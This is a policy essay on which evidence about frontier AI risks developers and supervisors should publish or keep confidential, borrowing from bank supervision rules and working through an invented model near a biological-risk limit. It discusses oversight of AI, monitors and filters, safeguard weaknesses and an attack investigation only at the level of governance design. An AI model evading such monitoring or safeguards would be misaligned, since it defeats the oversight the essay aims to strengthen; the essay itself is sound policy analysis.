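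There are good reasons to keep test methods and unfixed weaknesses confidential, but those reasons don't apply to conclusions about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. The fear of bank runs is mostly irrelevant to AI, so a formal line for AI oversight should make more of the overseer's own opinions public than bank supervision does.

### Who decides what outsiders see

Where no law applies, developers decide what to share and with whom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company half marks for its promise to share information with other companies and governments, because the promise relies on phrases such as "may" and "aim to".

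Developers have kept some control over what outside investigators publish. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, the terms allowed OpenAI to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which draws on private material from four companies, leaves out some context without marking each omission, whereas a bank that withheld a Pillar 3 figure would have to say so.

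Governments also improvise when they share information about AI risks. On 7 April 2026, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the chief executives of five large banks on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities, as Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* recounts. The secrecy was sensible because the banks needed time to fix their systems. But officials chose whom to invite, with no assurance that they would include a smaller bank or a hospital.

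People who prefer voluntary reporting can point to how much developers already volunteer. Anthropic gave METR access without being legally required to. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack publicly and to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, although the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents may have encouraged the second disclosure. A legal minimum could also lead companies to publish only what the law requires, if their lawyers start to question publishing more. Under one proposal, governments would authorise private bodies to oversee developers that opted in, and those developers would get some protection from lawsuits over misuse by their users.

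Steele (2026) draws the opposite lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. Steele gives self-regulatory organisations a narrow role and doesn't think they can replace public oversight.

Voluntary reporting is probably weakest when a developer has bad results, which is when it matters most. Charnock and colleagues suspect that developers will be more willing to commission a review when they expect good results. A chief executive can also withdraw a promise to report when it becomes expensive. The fear that a legal minimum would discourage further disclosure seems exaggerated, since some banks publish their Pillar 2 guidance although nothing obliges them to.

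### What a rule could standardise

A CET1 ratio can cover home loans, shipping loans and bonds in one number because losses on all of them are measured in money, and a euro of capital absorbs a euro of loss from any of them. AI safety has no common unit like this, so a model's score on a hacking test can't be added to its score on a virus test. There is also no reserve to absorb the harm if either score understates the risk.

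*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) tries to supply some common measures by translating six features of the Basel framework into rules for the models that developers use internally. It includes something like Pillar 3, under which developers would publish their computing use, safety test results and number of incidents. Riskier models would need larger "buffers", meaning more testing, more independent audits and tighter limits on the tools a model can use.

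The main measure of risk is called effective compute-at-risk:

risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. *A* is the model's autonomy compared with the most autonomous system in the industry, and *R* is its reach compared with the most widely used one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the invented developer's model has a *C* of 10^26 operations, an *A* of 0.8 and an *R* of 0.5. Its score is the product of the three, 4 × 10^25. An assessor who thought the model less autonomous might put *A* at 0.4, which would halve the score, though nobody knows whether the danger would be half as great.

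Mehta's second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour by an expert who can only send the model questions counts one-fifth as much as an hour by an equally independent expert who can study its inner workings. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. The third measure is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

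Mehta recognises that developers would try to improve their scores without reducing the risk, as banks have done with risk-weighted assets. Mehta suggests a remedy from Basel, in which developers would disclose both their own figure and one calculated from standard tables, so that a large gap between them would be visible. But bank regulators had decades of loan defaults to help them write their tables, and there is no comparable record for AI. Mehta also warns that ratios and buffers might import "the appearance of rigour" and give false assurance, and so proposes testing the scores in pilots. That is fair, but it means the scores aren't yet ready to publish as if they were capital ratios.

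AI oversight has no common measure like capital, which weakens the analogy. An ECB supervisor can tell a bank to hold 2% more capital, and everyone knows what that means. The supervisor of an AI developer would have to ask for particular tests and safeguards and explain why those were enough.

A rule could still standardise how developers describe their tests. A fixed form might include the test's name, who ran it, on which version of the model, whether the safeguards were on, and the results with and without the model's help. Readers could then compare developers who had run the same test, and see who hadn't run it. However, developers might start to prefer tests that fit the form. The Leap Journal (2026) makes a similar prediction about banks. If regulators demand ever more documentation of the AI that banks use, banks would choose models that are easy to document over the ones that suit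 them best.

Making developers account for what they withhold doesn't require a common measure. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of openness about an outside review: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. This improves on the explained omission rule in Pillar 3, where the bank justifies its own omissions. The definitions of sensitive information would need care. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits that let a developer redact "commercially sensitive" information, a category that could be interpreted to cover a great deal.

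Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. The clause might persuade more developers to take part, but some readers would wrongly assume that the review had found no problems.

### Readers with nothing to sell

Pillar 3 disclosure is for people who can withdraw their money. Someone who falls ill because a terrorist used an AI model to make a virus may never have heard of the developer. Mehta concludes that AI has no market discipline, which goes slightly too far, because developers have investors and business customers who might leave after a security breach. But those investors and customers mostly care about harm to themselves. A model whose risks fall on strangers can still be profitable, and its investors then gain from risks that others bear, much like the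 shareholders who wanted the invented bank to gamble with its creditors' money.

One suggestion is to make developers hold a financial reserve that grows with the risk of their models, so that investors would have a reason to read the safety reports. Regulators would first need a way to measure that risk.

This difference also weakens the analogy, because evidence that bank investors respond to stress tests does little to show who would respond to a safety report. Public disclosure about AI would have to work through people with other kinds of power. A prosecutor can compare a published promise with what the company did, a legislator can question the company about the promise, and a software company can fix a vulnerability it learns about. They need specific statements they can check more than they need a score.

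Publishing how AI is used in research could also make developers race harder, a risk that banks hardly face. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, and what safeguards and governance apply. The paper calls the racing risk minimal, since regulators and outside reviewers would be better able to oversee the companies. That is a good answer for evidence that goes to regulators, but it doesn't help much with publication, because a developer that reads how much faster its rival's research has become has a reason to hurry. A formal line between confidential and public evidence would allow officials to see these figures without showing them to competitors.

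### Pace, rescue and recall

Several other differences leave the case for two channels intact but affect how they should work.

| | Banks | Frontier AI developers | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Credit cycles last years | Capabilities change within weeks or quarters, according to Mehta | Confidential reports have to be more frequent |
| Rescue | A central bank can lend in an emergency | Nobody has an equivalent once a dangerous model has spread | Officials need the evidence before release, and preferably before internal use |
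| Recall | A supervisor can close a bank | People can keep running a model whose weights are public | Powers have to apply before the weights come out |
| How long secrets matter | An old examination soon loses its value | A monitoring flaw may last a day, while a way to make a virus stays dangerous | One expiry date for all secrets would be a mistake |

Governments will struggle to keep up with AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Bank supervisors face a similar problem, because a trading floor can lose millions in seconds. They can't intervene in individual trades, so they check a bank's limits and controls beforehand. AI supervisors would probably have to work the same way.

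### A supervisor who can act

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for copying bank supervision fairly directly. He describes supervision as the right to gather private information combined with discretion over what to do about it. Under his proposal, companies would have to accept supervision before they could legally train models above some threshold of computing power. Supervisors would get regular reports, ask for more when something worried them, and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes or revoke a licence.

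In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills thinks supervision suits AI because the gravest risks are still speculative. Detailed rules written now would soon be out of date, but a government that waited for proof of the risks would have no expertise when the proof came. Supervisors could learn in the meantime, and they would know about powerful models that developers use but haven't announced. Wills recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where supervision could work, and where the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion.

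*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses, much as a bank supervisor looks at the whole bank. Oversight would then cover a developer's internal models even if it never sold them.

A stronger version of Wills's idea is dedicated continuous supervision, in which a team follows a single company all year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Supporters of doing the same for AI argue that the worst accidents may happen between releases, when developers are using new models for their own research, and that a company can prepare for a scheduled inspection. Such supervision is expensive, and in the US only the nuclear and financial industries have anything as intensive. But only a few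 companies train the most capable models, so a government could afford it. The teams needn't work in the companies' offices, and British bank supervisors generally don't.

Even a permanent team sees mostly what the company selects and summarises for it. It may also fail to act on what it sees, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

Critics of confidential access fear capture, leaks and abuse by the government itself. The fear of capture is well founded, since developers pay far more than governments and employ many of the people who understand the subject. Banking, nuclear and auditing rules already require some officials or auditors to rotate, or to wait before they join a company they oversaw. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for evaluators, but warn that there are too few experts to exclude everyone with ties to a developer. Leaks are easier to limit, because evaluators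 can study the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and computers, much as American bank examiners now plan to do.

Abuse by governments gets less attention. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on capabilities, demand secret access to models or punish companies that fall out of favour. Proposed remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the data, and an end date for the system unless the legislature renews it. Publishing statistics on officials' requests would also help by giving the public some check on the supervisor, which the Federal Reserve's critics have found hard to get.

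Banks accept intrusive supervision partly because governments insure their deposits and lend to them in emergencies, which puts government money at risk. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, by Conti-Brown and Vanatta, describes supervision as government and banks managing financial risk together, with the government unable to give up control of the risk that remains. No government has promised to cover losses from AI, but the public would bear many of them anyway, which seems at least as good a reason for intrusive supervision of AI developers.

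The most important difference from banking is that many of the people who see confidential evidence about AI can't order companies to do anything. A private evaluator like METR can only make recommendations, and Charnock and colleagues admit that it may be hard to agree on a route for taking serious concerns to a government while the reviews are voluntary. The idea of giving AI regulators stronger powers goes back to at least 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed licences, site inspections and publicly naming companies that break the rules. The paper compares naming companies to the way financial supervisors publish sanctions for market abuse.

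According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), oversight of any kind can become a formality unless reviewers have expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act, and the evidence is complete enough to reveal problems.

A confidential channel could be worse than none if officials can't act on what they learn from it. They would know about a danger that they couldn't stop and weren't allowed to mention, and the developer could tell everyone that the government had seen the results. The EU now has the legal powers to avoid this, if it uses them. A country whose officials lack such powers should be slower to promise developers secrecy and begin with public disclosure.

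## Where should the line fall for AI evidence?

A government with real powers over frontier AI developers still has to decide who sees each piece of evidence. Banking law can't settle this because it wasn't written for evidence such as tests of whether a model could help someone make a virus. But AI regulators could adapt several bank supervision practices that don't depend on capital ratios or depositors' confidence.

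### Rules worth borrowing

Under the Basel Committee's *SRP99 Application guidance*, supervisors should publish the criteria they use to review banks, but they need to explain an increase in a bank's requirement only to that bank. An AI supervisor can't publish quite as much, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them. Driving examiners handle a similar problem by publishing the skills a learner must show but not the route. An AI supervisor could likewise keep the questions secret but publish the danger it tests for, the kind of people who take part, whether the safeguards are on, and what result counts as too risky. The White House's classified testing standards hide all of this, which seems like more secrecy than is needed to prevent cheating.

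A bank's P2R is public in the EU because it helps to determine when payouts stop. The closest AI equivalent is an order that changes what other people should do. If a supervisor lets a developer sell a model only to vetted customers, companies that planned to build products on it need to know. The notes and interview records behind the order can stay in the supervisor's files. Some orders would have to stay confidential until the developer had complied. For example, publishing an order to start monitoring a particular group of agents by Friday would reveal that nobody is monitoring them now.

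The main argument for keeping a bank's Pillar 2 guidance (P2G) private is that publishing it would turn it into a second minimum. That argument doesn't apply to AI. Unlike a bank, a developer isn't supposed to draw on its safety margin in a bad year, so it would do little harm if customers treated a supervisor's advice as a minimum. An AI supervisor might still give tentative advice in private while it was unsure.

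The Basel Committee's *DIS10 Definitions and applications* lets banks omit required details, with an explanation, in exceptional cases. AI developers would need a similar exception in every report on a biology test, and their omissions could then reveal the results. If a developer published step-by-step results when its model did badly and withheld them when it did well, readers would soon learn that missing results meant the model had done well. The regulator should therefore fix in advance which details every developer leaves out, whatever the results. A developer that left out anything else would have to explain why.

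Confidentiality should also expire. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 86/18* (2018), the *Baumeister* ruling requires an authority to judge whether information is confidential when it examines a request for disclosure, however it classified the information on arrival. This rule suits AI, unlike the ruling's five-year presumption or the 25 years in the American proposals. When it examines a request, an AI supervisor could ask whether the developer has since fixed the flaw or released the model.

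*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a similar idea for researchers, who could register that they are withholding something, explain why, and release the material once the risk has fallen or a safeguard exists. But whoever holds a secret can always claim that the time hasn't come, so each restriction needs a date on which someone other than the developer reconsiders it. Some information, such as instructions for making a virus, would presumably stay secret after every review.

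Finally, a senior officer of an AI developer should confirm that the process was sound, as Basel asks of a bank's officer, and also that the published summary agrees with the full report and omits nothing that would change a reader's conclusion. Charnock and colleagues want one senior employee to be accountable for a developer's response to outside findings, but they warn that this person may have reasons to play the findings down, or too little authority to act on them. This is a reason for the chief executive or a board member to sign.

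The signature would mean little unless someone with access to the full report could check it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) quotes a good description of an outside review limited to what the developer chooses to show: "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond signatures by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

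### Proposals for sharing in tiers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to governments and to one another, and that independent experts in universities and civil society receive key information and advise both governments and developers. Reporting to competitors has no close parallel in Pillar 2, since supervisors don't routinely send one bank's examination report to another. It makes more sense in AI, where a technique that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on a competitor's.

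*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants supported sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted to vary the threat models each audience receives according to its security clearance or legal mandate. Participants also worried that a developer that discloses a danger before it has a remedy could face lawsuits or a ruined reputation, so they suggested "safe harbours" that would legally protect those who disclose early. This protection should presumably cover the act of reporting but not any carelessness it reveals.

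*Epistemic Norms* offers researchers three options that are more open than its last resort, a registered restriction. They can publish everything, publish with redactions and a logged reason, or give vetted outsiders the access they need to repeat the work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* has only two tiers, a public summary and a detailed private report to regulators or trusted evaluators.

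These proposals largely agree that there should be tiers, but they offer less guidance on who should assign evidence to each tier. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* leaves the choice to developers until the risks of disclosure are clearer. That is understandable for a voluntary scheme, but a law that did the same would mostly formalize current practice, in which developers already choose what to disclose.

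### Eight kinds of evidence

The table below is one way for a regulator to make the choice itself.

| Evidence | Who gets it | When | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | Everyone, in full | Before the developer first uses a model they cover | Companies that have to publish promises may make vaguer ones |
| Evaluation scores | Public: scores in a fixed form, with margins of error. Supervisor: the raw results too | Supervisor before wide internal use, public by release | A good score on a weak test looks reassuring |
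| Test methods | Public: what the test measures, who ran it and how. Supervisor: the questions and the marking | With the scores; the questions, if harmless, once the developer retires the test | Outsiders can't fully judge a test without its questions |
| Details of dangerous capabilities | Supervisor and a few cleared specialists | As soon as the developer finds them, with regular reviews but no automatic expiry | Officials may leak the details or exploit them |
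| Security weaknesses | Supervisor and any developer likely to share the weakness, later the public | At once; public after the fix, with a review date in case there is none | Some weaknesses have no complete fix, so publication helps attackers |
| Incidents | The organisation harmed and the supervisor, then the public | Within days; public once the danger has passed | Developers may look less hard for incidents that they must report |
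| Internal use of unreleased models | Public: a summary. Supervisor: the details | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | Rivals may learn how far ahead a developer is, and hurry |
| The supervisor's own findings | Public: conclusions and binding conditions. Working papers stay private | After a short period for the developer to reply and make repairs | Officials may soften conclusions that they have to publish |

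Safety policies are easy to assign to the public side, because several developers already publish theirs and California requires large developers to do so. There is a risk that the policies will contain vague promises, but a supervisor can ask the developer what a phrase means and publish the answer.

Even a supervisor with full access to the developer might not see enough. *Key Institutional Considerations* separates "upstream" information, about how the developer built and tested a model, from "downstream" information, about how people deploy and use it. Upstream information includes training data, error records and interviews with staff. Other companies hold much of the downstream information. Bank examiners find most of what they need inside the bank, but an AI supervisor would also need the right to question a developer's large customers.

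The need to hide security weaknesses justifies less secrecy than developers might like. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* distinguishes the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the monitors and filters that catch violations. A description of the training generally won't reveal a specific weakness, so a developer can publish it from the start. Descriptions of the monitors and filters need more care because they could reveal one.

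For incidents, the order of disclosure matters more than how much eventually becomes public, as the Medicare breach showed. The best answer to the objection about looking less hard for incidents is probably for officials to check samples of the agents' logs themselves.

For internal use, the same paper suggests four items to start with:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
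- how far its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards it has for the internal models
- what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews

None of these would help a rival much in building a better model. The share of computing power that a developer gives to internal models is more sensitive. The paper would let developers publish a simplified version of that figure, or report it privately where even the simplified version might speed up a race.

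The paper also reports METR's worry that developers who must publish the results of their internal reviews may review themselves less closely. This is the same frankness argument that applies to bank supervision. It suggests that developers should give their self-criticism to the supervisor, which would then publish a conclusion in its own name.

Publishing conclusions puts pressure on the supervisor, and could make officials who are already as cautious as Silicon Valley Bank's examiners even more so. An AI supervisor might reduce the pressure by also publishing how confident it is and what it didn't examine, which a single grade from 1 to 5 can't show. Some officials would still hedge, but publishing a hedged conclusion seems better than keeping a blunt one confidential, because outsiders can challenge what is published.

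### Averages over a handful of companies

Bank supervisors can publish averages instead of naming banks. But the secrecy rule quoted in *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Ewald Baumeister* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018) allows this only if readers can't identify individual firms, so deleting the names isn't enough.

The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025) gives an average overall score of 2.5 for 105 banks. If this is a simple average rounded to one decimal place, the 105 scores could add up to anything between about 257 and 268. Even someone who knew 104 of the scores couldn't work out the last one, because the total is uncertain by more than 10 points and the scale only runs from 1 to 4.

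If a supervisor scored five AI developers on the same scale and published an average of 2.5, rounded to one decimal place, the scores would total between 12.25 and 12.75. Anyone who knew four of the scores could narrow the fifth to a half-point range.

Counts reveal more because they aren't rounded. Suppose a yearly report lists nine incidents at five developers, and four of them have already published their own, which total six. Readers can then work out that the fifth had three.

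Even the ECB has to be careful with small groups. In one chart it merged corporate lenders with development lenders "to preserve statistical confidentiality". It also reports that 6.7% of the banks with a score of 2 in 2024 improved the next year, which fits one bank out of 15. A reader may guess that a single bank moved up, but it could be any of about 100 banks.

The same goes for the newer figures in trend.at's *EZB* (2026), which reports that 14 banks received binding leverage requirements and five received non-binding leverage guidance. If a supervisor announced that two of five AI developers had received orders, people would start guessing which two, and the companies' staff and the press would probably identify them within days. A developer wrongly suspected might have to reveal its private dealings with the supervisor to clear its name.

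A supervisor could publish wider ranges, merge categories or combine several years to keep each company's results confidential. With five companies, it would have to make the figures so vague that readers learned very little. Because averages rarely protect AI developers, the supervisor would do better to decide for each finding whether to publish it under the company's name or keep it private. Some findings that a bank supervisor would publish only as part of an average should therefore be public in AI.

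### International panels as a third reader

The UN's scientific panel and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mostly have to rely on what developers publish, though their experts are neither supervisors nor ordinary members of the public.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence doesn't need all the evidence a supervisor needs. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a strictly scientific, non-political mandate to document where scientists agree and disagree. For that, the panel doesn't need a working jailbreak or the questions in a test of a model's virus knowledge. It could use test results for unreleased models, with margins of error, along with outlines of the methods, summaries of incidents and the supervisors' conclusions. The main advantage would be comparing several developers' results, which a reader of one company's report can't do.

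Giving the UN panel's members this access would be hard. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against the panel's members, while Russia and China voted in favour. Much of the evidence belongs to American companies, and the US government is unlikely to encourage them to share it with a panel whose members it voted against. Leaks are another concern. Bank supervisors in the EU share findings with foreign authorities only if those authorities have equivalent secrecy rules, but the panel's members come from dozens of countries with no common secrecy law.

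A small subgroup might be more realistic. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) describes one for a different purpose, checking papers at a large AI conference when the evidence is too sensitive to publish. Five to seven reviewers would serve fixed three-year terms and read the material through accounts that log what they open. An evaluation organisation that got most of its money from one frontier developer couldn't supply a reviewer. The reviewers would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words, signed by role rather than name, on whether the evidence was adequate.

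For an international panel, the subgroup could state what kinds of material it had read, how many developers had supplied it, and what it had requested but not received. Mainly, it would explain whether the private evidence supported, weakened or changed the panel's conclusions from public sources. A sentence such as "published evidence understates the help that current models give to untrained people" would be very useful to a health ministry without revealing figures or company names. Developers could warn the subgroup about dangerous details, but they shouldn't be able to veto its conclusion.

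Scientists will object that a scientific report should rest on evidence other scientists can check. When the UN panel's report came out, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called its findings on workers and inequality "independently verified" on the United Nations website. Nobody outside the subgroup could verify a statement about secret test results. The panel could at least keep such statements in a separate section and not base any main conclusion on them alone.

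A subgroup of seven would also be politically awkward. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel has to balance independence, expertise and political legitimacy. The subgroup could be expert and discreet, but most governments would have no national on it and would have to trust its judgment.

For some questions, the panel might not need to read anything secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, ran with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. They put a model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer. This is meant to stop the tester from copying the model and the developer from reading the questions. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

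The trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a public set of questions, so neither needed protection. It showed that a government and a company can agree on joint control of a test, but engineers would still have to make it work for models of today's size. If they did, a panel could run its own questions on unreleased models instead of relying on developers' summaries.

### A model near a biological limit

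In the invented developer's virus test, untrained people got 12 of 20 steps right with the model and 5 without it. Suppose the developer's published safety policy sets a limit of 13, above which it must hold the model back until it has stronger safeguards.

Twenty people took the test with the model, and the standard deviation of their results was 4 steps. The margin of error for the average is about 2 × 4 ÷ √20, or 1.8 steps, so the true average could be from about 10 to 14. The developer can truthfully announce that its model scored below the limit, although the model may well be above it.

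Voluntary promises might not cover a score one step short of the limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked down a promise to inform governments for vagueness, and that promise applies only to a model that has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

Under the allocation above, three groups of readers would each get part of the report.

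| Part of the report | Public, at release | Supervisor, within days of the result | Panel's subgroup, at its next session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 12 steps against 5, the limit of 13 and the margin of error | The same, with every participant's results | The public figures, even if the model is still unreleased, beside other developers' |
| Test | Who ran it, how many people took part, whether the safeguards were on | The steps themselves and the full transcripts | A general outline, without the steps |
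| Safeguards | What kind they are, and whether outsiders tested them | Full descriptions and every known way round them | The supervisor's opinion of how well they work |
| What is missing | A list, with reasons | Nothing | A list, with reasons |
| Supervisor's decision | Conclusion and conditions | Working papers | Conclusion and the main reasons |

The supervisor would probably first order a repeat of the test with more people. Testing four times as many people would halve the margin of error to 0.9. If the average stayed at 12, the true figure would probably lie between 11.1 and 12.9, just under the limit, and the supervisor could allow the release. It might also require the developer to keep its biology filters on for every customer and not to publish the model's weights. Those two conditions should be public, because customers may otherwise ask for a version without filters and not know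 why they can't have one.

If the developer kept using the model internally without releasing it, the public would learn from its next 90-day summary that an unreleased model had come close to a limit. The panel's subgroup might write that, in private results from several developers, models gave untrained people more help than in published results, and that the tests were small. If only this developer had supplied results, that statement would identify it, so the subgroup should wait for results from others or ask the developer's permission.

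Dividing the evidence this way carries a risk, because a would-be attacker who reads that this model scored 12 and a rival's scored 7 learns which one to try. But the score doesn't help the attacker make the virus, and attackers can already guess that the most capable models are the most useful. Publishing only at release, when the filters are in place and outsiders have tried to break them, reduces the danger further. In return, a customer or a member of parliament can see how close the model is to the limit.

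If an outside evaluator had found the result and the developer refused to repeat the test, the evaluator would need someone to report it to. Charnock and colleagues propose going first to the senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in the most serious cases to a government body, with a largely unredacted report.

The developer could also avoid the problem by raising the limit. Signature Bank raised its liquidity limits after breaching them, and an AI developer that scores 12 may offer scientific reasons for raising its limit to 15. Sometimes the reasons will be sound, because early limits are partly guesses. California already makes large developers publish and justify such changes. A supervisor could also require the developer to keep reporting its results against the old limit for a year, so that readers can see whether the model became safer or only the limit changed.
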